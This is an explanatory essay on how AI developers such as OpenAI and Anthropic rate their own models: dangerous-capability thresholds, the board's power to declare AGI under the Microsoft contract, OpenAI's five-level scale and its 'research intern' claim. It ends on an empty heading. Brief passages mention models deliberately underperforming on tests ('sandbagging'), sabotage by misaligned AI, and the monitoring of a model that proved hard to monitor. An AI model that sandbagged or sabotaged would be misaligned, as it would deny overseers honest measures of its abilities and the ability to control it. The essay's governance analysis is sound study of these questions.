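# How AI developers certify the capability levels of their own systems

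## What a developer decides when it rates its own AI system

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that one of its unreleased models had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had defined that level, chosen the tests and decided that the model had reached it. In the same post, it judged its safeguards good enough to release the model.

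Self-certification is a developer's own formal decision that its system has, or has not, reached a stated level. The developers concerned are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has published a policy describing abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if it found them. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December. Outside approval plays little part. The US government's review of new models before release is voluntary, and Europe has no check before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Developers currently decide for themselves which of them must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate,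 though Anthropic writes in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that third parties should probably make these decisions.

The recorded decision is called a determination, and an executive's remark does not count as one. OpenAI launched Astra two days after the announcement about it, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can. Brockman did not confirm a formal declaration when asked whether OpenAI was making one. According to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

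### Three kinds of verdict

A developer can declare that a system is AGI, that it has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, or that it has reached a step on a scale of progress. These declarations have very different consequences.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI judged that it had reached AGI. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI's board had the power to make that judgment, and Microsoft's existing licences to OpenAI's technology would then end. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement that required a panel of independent experts to verify any such declaration. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through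 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Amazon's contract with OpenAI may still contain a similar clause. GeekWire reports that Amazon could have to invest a further $35 billion if OpenAI reaches a milestone redacted in the public filing, and journalists have guessed that the milestone is AGI. Apart from that possible investment, the publicly known consequences of OpenAI declaring AGI are now slight. The Charter does commit OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting, but only if another project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

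A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards or review once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each field has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once connected to equipment. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.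 Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields.

Scales of progress measure how far AI development has advanced rather than how dangerous a system is. OpenAI announced one in July 2024, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, wondered where AGI was on it. Google DeepMind had outlined five levels of AGI the year before, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the lowest, "Emerging", as matching unskilled humans. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not tie safeguards to any step on the company's scale. A company that rates its own system on a scale of progress tells staff, investors or the public how far along it thinks it is, without committing itself to any action.

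None of these verdicts implies another. For example, a model can be excellent at breaking into computers and still fall well short of doing most economically valuable work.

### The six parts of a determination

Any formal rating has six parts: the definition of the level, the evidence, the decision-maker, the standard of proof, the consequence and the disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic have put all six in writing for dangerous capabilities, so their rules are the best example.

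Small differences in how a developer defines a capability threshold can determine whether its system meets it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. A company that progressed three times as fast as before because of AI would meet Anthropic's doubling test but not OpenAI's speed test. Developers can also change their definitions, as Anthropic did with this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

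OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. If doubt remains, it can order a "deep dive," which can include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside evaluators. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to draw that ability out.

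At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy.

The standard of proof is how sure the decider has to be. OpenAI asks for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which gives the people judging a lot of discretion.

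A capability rating binds some developers more firmly than others. The Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release. Anthropic's policy used to work similarly, but since a rewrite in February 2026 it has separated what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that stops by itself may leave AI development to less careful ones. But once a model crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic must still show the full text of its Risk Report, a periodic account of its models' risks, to at least one outside reviewer if it has cut important information from the public version.

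For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results and its reasoning, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. It went further with Astra, announcing its suspicions weeks before release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, must acknowledge each redaction, and shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees.

### Rating the model and rating its safeguards

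A capability rating covers what a model could do for someone who had got past every protection. The release decision also depends on whether those protections hold, which developers assess using separate evidence.

OpenAI assesses a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. In 2025 it stopped repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a practice it called flawed. Such tests can mislead because a model that refuses every question in them may still answer a cleverly disguised one. The Safeguards Report must cover both malicious users and a model that does harm of its own accord. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently"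 minimize the risk. It has no numerical threshold for this, and it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

A high capability rating does not by itself prevent a model's release, so OpenAI could rate Astra Critical and also judge it fit for release in the same announcement.

Anthropic has changed what its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) mean, which makes this harder to follow. ASLs at first labelled both models and protections. Since October 2024 they have labelled only sets of safeguards, so "an ASL-3 model" strictly means a model behind ASL-3 protections. Those protections include automated filters, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic found listing controls in advance too rigid for future capability levels, so it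 now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make.

### Showing that a threshold is crossed, or ruling it out

Tests often leave a developer unsure, and then the standard of proof decides the matter. A developer may treat a model as below the threshold until the evidence shows that it is above. Under a rule-out standard the default is reversed: the model counts as over the threshold unless the developer can show that it is not. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed at 30%. A developer that has to show a crossing would leave its safeguards as they were. One that has to rule a crossing out would strengthen them. (The figure is only an illustration; neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a probability.)

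Anthropic adopted a standard of this kind in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". It reasoned that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Under this standard, it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having found that the model had crossed the threshold.

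The Preparedness Framework contains no general rule of this sort, but OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI made its firm finding 25 days later. Such caution also takes computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes extending OpenAI's monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it covers.

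The case for requiring developers to rule out a dangerous capability is that a poor test score is weak evidence of safety if tests give only a lower bound on ability. It is weaker still if a model might underperform on purpose, which OpenAI tracks as "sandbagging". But it is hard to prove a negative. As models improve, fewer of them will be clearly far from any threshold, and a standard that gives the same answer every time tells readers very little. A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because the model is dangerous or because the tests are poor. The standard also lets a developer strengthen its safeguards without ever settling whether the model needed them. Strengthening them first is probably right in an emergency, but the public may wait a long time to learn the answer.

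Anthropic's current policy mixes the two approaches, so the burden of proof varies by threshold. Its automated-research threshold applies if the company "determines" that the conditions hold, which requires a positive finding. However, an expected doubling of progress is enough, and automation need only be a plausible cause. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies as soon as it is plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects.

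### Who can decide for the company

A determination counts because someone with authority makes it in the company's name, and that authority depends on the company's legal form. A nonprofit has no owners to pay and must devote its money to a stated purpose, but it can control a business as its nonprofit parent. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Under the October 2025 arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation started with 26% of the business, OpenAI Group, compared with Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation still controls the business because it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time.

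OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Such a company can make profits for its shareholders, but its founding document also states a public purpose. Its directors must balance the shareholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of other people the company affects, and the law largely lets them decide how much weight to give each.

A corporation's board of directors has ultimate charge of it. Directors owe the corporation a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. Under OpenAI's Charter, the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to act for someone else's benefit, and it is hard to see how humanity would enforce this one in court. But the board's ordinary powers are real. The nonprofit's directors needed no permission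 from Microsoft or anyone else to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

A company's board delegates most decisions to officers such as the chief executive. An officer's decision stands as the company's own, but the board can limit or overrule it, or take the power back. OpenAI and Anthropic both make threshold decisions under this delegated authority. OpenAI's chief executive can act without waiting for the SAG, whose members the company's leadership appoints, and the board may reverse the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO must report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to have no financial stake in the company. They need approval from both only when their case for going ahead relies heavily on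 the risks that other developers' systems already pose. By contrast, TechRepublic reported that as of September 2025, OpenAI's board itself decided whether AGI had been reached.

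## OpenAI's board and the power to declare AGI

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI, but the board's power to declare AGI does not come from it. The Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and sets out principles on sharing benefits, safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It never mentions the board, and it does not assign anyone to decide when a system meets the definition. The Charter also includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival. Its example of a trigger is a rival with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it does not name anyone to estimate that chance.

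### Where OpenAI wrote the power down

In June 2023, five years after its Charter, OpenAI wrote on a web page about its structure that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky*. The next sentence repeated the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, which may be why people confuse the two texts. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes both sentences and reports that OpenAI's licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft did not cover AGI. Those terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", in the wording given by Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023).

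The distinction between AGI and "pre-AGI" technology predates that page. Willison traces it to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its pre-AGI technologies and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The 36-page contract from that year became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, which is the same as the Charter's except that "systems" is changed to "a system".

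It is less clear whether the contract named the board as judge. Musk alleged that the Microsoft licence made the board responsible for determining when AGI had arrived, and that the board had made no such finding. In its April 2025 court answer, OpenAI (2025) denied the paragraph containing these allegations, conceding only that a January 2023 agreement licensed its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft. Because the paragraph made several claims, the denial does not show which of them OpenAI disputed. It is not an admission that the board had found AGI, nor is it good evidence that the board lacked the power to decide, since OpenAI had publicly said less than two years earlier that the board had that power.

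### A sole judge with no published procedure

Under OpenAI's 2023 description, once the board concluded that a system met the definition of AGI, Microsoft would have no right to that system. TechRepublic later described Microsoft's existing licences as ending altogether once the board declared AGI, but OpenAI had written only that the licences did not cover the AGI system itself. Under that narrower wording, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models.

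OpenAI had made public three of the six parts of a determination: the definition, the decision-maker and the consequence. It had not said what evidence the board would need, how sure the directors had to be, or whether they would have to explain their decision to anyone. It also had not said whether directors who worked for the company could take part. That would have mattered in November 2023, when three of the six directors Gizmodo listed, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, ran the company.

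There was apparently a second, financial definition. In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is very different from the Charter's, since a popular product could pass it while being worse than people at most jobs. It would also have left the board less room for judgement, though still some, because deciding whether a system has the "ability to generate" those profits requires a forecast. It is unclear how this test fitted with OpenAI's public statement that the board decides.

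OpenAI has defined AGI inconsistently elsewhere too, so a director who wanted to apply the company's definition would first have had to choose one. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. The 2025 court answer combines this with the work-based definition, requiring AGI to be generally smarter than humans and able to outperform them at most economically valuable work.

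The Information reported on the day of closing arguments in the 2026 trial that AGI was central to Musk's claims, but that the lawyers had hardly discussed it directly. The judge had told the jury that this was not a technical case and had barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so the board was no longer the sole judge, at least for contractual purposes. The companies did not announce who would appoint the panel, how many members it would have, what evidence they would see or how long they could take. Without those details, it is hard to judge how independent the panel would be. A panel picked by OpenAI alone would be a much weaker check than one that both companies had to agree on.

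The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It therefore protected Microsoft, which stood to lose rights and income if OpenAI declared too early. It did not protect against OpenAI building something that met the definition and never declaring it, a failure that arguably matters more to everyone else. The companies also wrote that "OpenAI" would make the declaration, without mentioning the board. The decision to declare AGI presumably remained the board's, but the board could have delegated it.

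The same agreement changed what a declaration would do, and the April 2026 amendment changed it again.

| | OpenAI's 2023 description | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The board | OpenAI declares, then the panel verifies | The announcement mentions no AGI decision |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Lasts through 2032 and includes models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Lasts through 2032; no longer exclusive |
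| Microsoft's rights to research methods | No separate rule given | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Applies only to pre-AGI technology, like other commercial terms | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |

The second row shows the most important change. In 2023, declaring AGI would have denied Microsoft access to the system. From October 2025, Microsoft had rights to post-AGI models too, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". A verified AGI declaration could have ended its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030, but the companies did not count a model's architecture or weights among those methods, so Microsoft would have kept the model itself.

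Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI on its own or with others. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* calls this a major shift, because the earlier terms had banned Microsoft from doing so without OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, limits on computing power would apply until AGI was declared. The limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they probably had little immediate effect.

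### What is left after April 2026

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On April 27 they announced the amendment in the table's last column. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and notes that The Verge did too. His conclusion rests on the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which OpenAI applied only to the revenue share. The company did not mention the panel or the research rights that had depended on the panel's verdict, so those rights could in principle have kept their AGI trigger. However, Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and he was in a position to know, so the clause is almost certainly gone.

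OpenAI's current page on its structure still includes the Charter's definition of AGI but no longer has the sentence about the board. The directors can still declare AGI under their ordinary authority over the company, but no published rule requires them to consider the matter, and a declaration would not change Microsoft's terms. AGI has also become less prominent in how the company describes itself. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that new principles Altman published in 2026 deal more with the present and less with a future AGI than the Charter did.

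### Does GPT-6 Astra meet the definition?

If the directors did consider whether Astra qualifies as AGI, they could start with the capabilities presented at its launch. In OpenAI's video demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI also reported that Astra could lay out a circuit board, animate a car transmission and draft a tax return, and that it had helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Franzen (2026) writes in *Welcome to the AGI era* that Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does.

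All of this is work at a computer, but the Charter doesn't exclude physical work such as nursing, plumbing or picking fruit. Suppose that computer work makes up 60% of the value of all paid work, and that Astra outperforms people at 75% of it. Astra passes if the directors ignore physical work. If they include it, Astra outperforms people at 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the total, which is less than half, so it fails. To pass without doing any physical work, it would then need to outperform people at more than 83% of computer work.

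Reliability could change the answer again. A system that does a task well in a demonstration may still make serious mistakes in daily use, and Fried noted at the launch that it remained to be seen how often Astra would make critical errors in real use. If its errors were too serious in a third of the computer tasks where it otherwise outperforms people, its share of computer tasks would fall from 75% to 50%, which is not "most" even for a director who excludes physical work.

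The definition doesn't mention cost. If "outperform" means producing better work at any price, then a model that costs more than an accountant and prepares a slightly better tax return has outperformed the accountant. Few employers would agree. Anthropic included the words "at competitive cost" in its own threshold for replacing researchers, and OpenAI could have added a similar condition. The directors would also have to choose which workers Astra must outperform, since outperforming the average bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming a good one.

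"Highly autonomous" is also hard to apply, because a model may be able to finish a job alone while its developer has good reason not to let it. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than it wanted, and Amelia Glaese, one of its research vice-presidents, told reporters that more autonomous models need more trust. If Astra completes a tax return without help but a person has to check it before filing, directors could disagree about whether Astra is autonomous.

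The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so several specialised systems might together meet its definition by outperforming people at most work, whereas the 2019 contract required a single system to do it. The value of work also changes over time. Once a machine does a task cheaply, people pay less for it, so that task makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. Doing tasks cheaply could therefore lower a model's score, unless the directors fixed the list of tasks and prices at some date.

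Astra has a good claim to be AGI if OpenAI's definition is read generously, counting only computer work and judging the system by its best results at any price. The more natural reading of "most economically valuable work" includes physical jobs and requires the system to do the work dependably, and OpenAI's launch evidence does not show that Astra meets that standard. Two honest directors could therefore look at the same tests and disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

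### What Brockman said, and what the board has not

Brockman's comments on Astra are genuine, and several reporters published them on the day. Fried reports that when asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model." Fried adds that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler quotes a report in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The accounts differ on whether he was speaking for OpenAI. Franzen writes that the company thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. But Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman personally thought "we're there". Horne's account fits better with Brockman's reply when reporters asked about a formal declaration.

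He could not have made the board's determination alone, even under the 2023 rule. He was a director then, but OpenAI's current structure page does not list him as one.

There is no sign that the board has ever determined that OpenAI has reached AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft described a declaration as a possible future event, and in February 2026 they still had a process in place for one. A secret finding is possible but unlikely, because OpenAI would have had a strong financial reason to use it until April 2026, yet it kept sharing revenue with Microsoft.

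Executives have talked about AGI much more freely. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Altman as saying that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The Decoder reports that in August 2025 he called AGI "not a super useful term". Later that year he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. None of these remarks changed any contract, as a determination by the board would have done while the clause lasted.

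### Is a mission-bound board the right judge?

The case for the board begins with the duties of the nonprofit's directors, who did not owe investors a profit. According to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, the 2018 term sheet for the planned for-profit put the mission ahead of making money and said the directors' duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit". In it, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. When OpenAI announced the for-profit in 2019, it put the new business under the nonprofit board's control and made the Charter's aims its first obligation. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that this structure, with its limit on shareholders' returns, aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome.

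Having a board decide a question like this also has some merit. Much of the verdict on Astra depends on which work counts and how many mistakes are acceptable. An expert can measure an error rate but has no special authority to say what rate is low enough for AGI. If someone has to make that choice for the company, it may as well be people with a legal duty to its mission.

Critics doubt that the duty would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to resist the pull of profit, according to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*. But when OpenAI's board used that discretion to dismiss Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated. The article treats this as a sign that the company may already have drifted far from its initial commitments. If the board could not keep Altman out,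 it might well have struggled to deny Microsoft a finished AGI system.

Critics also object to the restructuring. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI's board presented the idea as a way to leave the nonprofit better funded and better placed to pursue its mission (OpenAI, 2024). The campaigners disagreed on the issue that concerned them most, whether the nonprofit would govern AGI. Not For Private Gain's *November update* includes a table that lists "Nonprofit governance of AGI when developed" as "Yes" under the old structure and "No" under the new. According to the same table, the new structure does keep the Charter's promise to stop and assist a rival.

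The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation retains some control over the company because it can replace OpenAI Group's directors. It could in principle install a board that would withhold an AGI system from sale. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, where they must weigh shareholders' returns as well as the mission. The exception in the plan OpenAI announced was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote. A second director was due to begin serving only on the Foundation's board within a year.

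The critics have a stronger case about AGI itself. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit's directors could keep a system out of Microsoft's licence just by determining that it was AGI. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, and the board cannot end it by declaring one of them AGI.

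## OpenAI's internal scales of progress towards AGI

OpenAI's executives began describing progress on a five-level scale while the company's board still had the power to declare AGI. They showed staff the scale at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the scale. The table compares the short wording of OpenAI's document, as given in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), with Bloomberg's descriptions.

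| Level | Name | OpenAI's short wording | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
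| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The short description of Level 2, "human-level problem-solving", sounds more demanding than the longer one, in which the problems only have to be basic and the person used for comparison has no tools. The two descriptions of Level 4 seem to cover different abilities. A model that suggests a useful experiment to a chemist has aided in invention, but the chemist may still have done the inventing. The difficulty of Level 5 depends heavily on which organisation OpenAI has in mind, since a three-person accountancy firm and a car manufacturer are both organisations.

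The scale has no level for AGI. Goldman asked whether OpenAI would claim it at Level 4, Level 5 or a future Level 6. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the higher levels describe superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. That seems right for Level 5 if the organisation is a large one, because no single person can do the work of a car manufacturer. OpenAI would then reach AGI before Level 5. Axios also complained that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

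### Where OpenAI has placed its systems

OpenAI's executives told staff at the July 2024 meeting that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. A person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously said the executives also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed some human-like reasoning. Goldman suspected that the placement was convenient because it showed OpenAI neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead unnecessarily. Goldman was guessing at motives, but outsiders had no test results to check the placement against.

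Two months later, at a T-Mobile event, Altman moved OpenAI up the scale, placing its new o1 model at the beginning of Level 2. He expected Level 3 to follow "relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He cited o1's ability to reason, which let it plan an approach before answering.

OpenAI had also just rated o1 for danger, and it explained that rating more fully. It called the model a "medium risk" because of its persuasiveness and the help it could give with weapons. It had found that o1 could make building a weapon easier for people who already had some knowledge, but would not enable novices to build one from scratch.

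When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, Brockman called it a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026) and spoke of an AGI era. Neither phrase corresponds to a level on the 2024 scale.

### The missing procedure and the unpublished paper

OpenAI has not published a procedure for assigning the levels, including which tests a system must pass, what score it needs or who decides. Nor has it said that anything happens when a system reaches a new level. Bloomberg reported that executives and other senior leaders had put the scale together, that OpenAI considered it a work in progress, and that the company would collect feedback on it from employees, investors and the board. The board alone could declare AGI, but there is no sign that it was meant to apply the scale.

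Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had written a longer account of its five levels, in a paper called *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, but had not released it. According to Wired's sources, the paper's specific claims about future capabilities could have complicated a declaration of AGI, and the possibility of such a declaration gave OpenAI some leverage in its negotiations with Microsoft. OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

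The concern makes sense given the contract at the time. If OpenAI had published a paper placing its best model at Level 2, and its board had declared a slightly better model to be AGI six months later, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute the declaration. A detailed scale could also have helped outsiders argue that OpenAI had reached AGI and had not said so. OpenAI's reply is consistent with the little it has said publicly about the levels, but it does not explain why the paper stayed unpublished. The AGI clause is now almost certainly gone, so the negotiations with Microsoft are no longer much of a reason to withhold the paper.

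### The research intern

OpenAI's next measure of progress came with deadlines, so it would be visible if the company missed them. In October 2025, Altman and Pachocki announced that the company planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. "We may totally fail at this goal," Altman wrote, in a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He thought being open about the goal was in the public interest because of its potential impact.

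On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The post was a formal company statement, although it had no named author, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Altman repeated the claim three weeks later to 2,500 people at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*.

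The definition had changed a little by then. In March 2026, The Decoder reported, Pachocki described the intern as a system that could take over jobs needing a few days of human work. By September the definition was a system that could carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction does not weaken the definition much, because people direct human interns too. "Well-defined" probably matters more, since a large part of research is working out exactly what to test. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted these qualifiers and complained that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result.

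Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers use agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. For every eight-hour workday of human labour, the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours.

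OpenAI was counting how long its agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total. Kahn described the figure as three days of "research output" for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* was more careful, treating it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers the agents could replace.

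The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had grown significantly over the same period, which could explain part of the rise. It also expected overall research progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

The success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. However, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed at those more often than at the rest, the published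 rates are too high.

At DevDay, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, gave a more direct figure, saying that the company's models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. The definition mentions tasks of a few days, which are harder. As a rough illustration, if a three-day task were three day-long tasks in a row, each with a 35% chance of success, an agent would complete all three unaided only about 4% of the time (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). Real research doesn't divide up this neatly, and a researcher who corrected the agent every evening could greatly raise its chances. But whether the agent met the definition would then depend on how much correction is allowed, and OpenAI's definition sets no limit.

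OpenAI has probably met its own definition, which is easy to meet because it sets no minimum success rate. A system that completes some multi-day tasks with frequent help would qualify. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced, and that people set research priorities and chose which results to pursue.

The 2028 goal has moved further. In October 2025 it was a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that by March 2028, AI systems working in tandem with OpenAI's staff might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research. By September, OpenAI was describing an automated researcher that could work under human supervision. The company could meet the June version while falling well short of the original. None of these descriptions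 includes a test, so OpenAI can still choose a version that its system meets.

It is also unclear where the September results belong on the five-level scale, as OpenAI could make a reasonable case for Level 2, 3 or 4. Patwardhan told the DevDay audience that OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 maths problems that had been open for decades. If a proof counts as an invention, this work meets the short wording of Level 4. But agents often needed help with a single day's work, so they may not have reached Level 3, where a system acts for several days.

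### What would make a scale a certification

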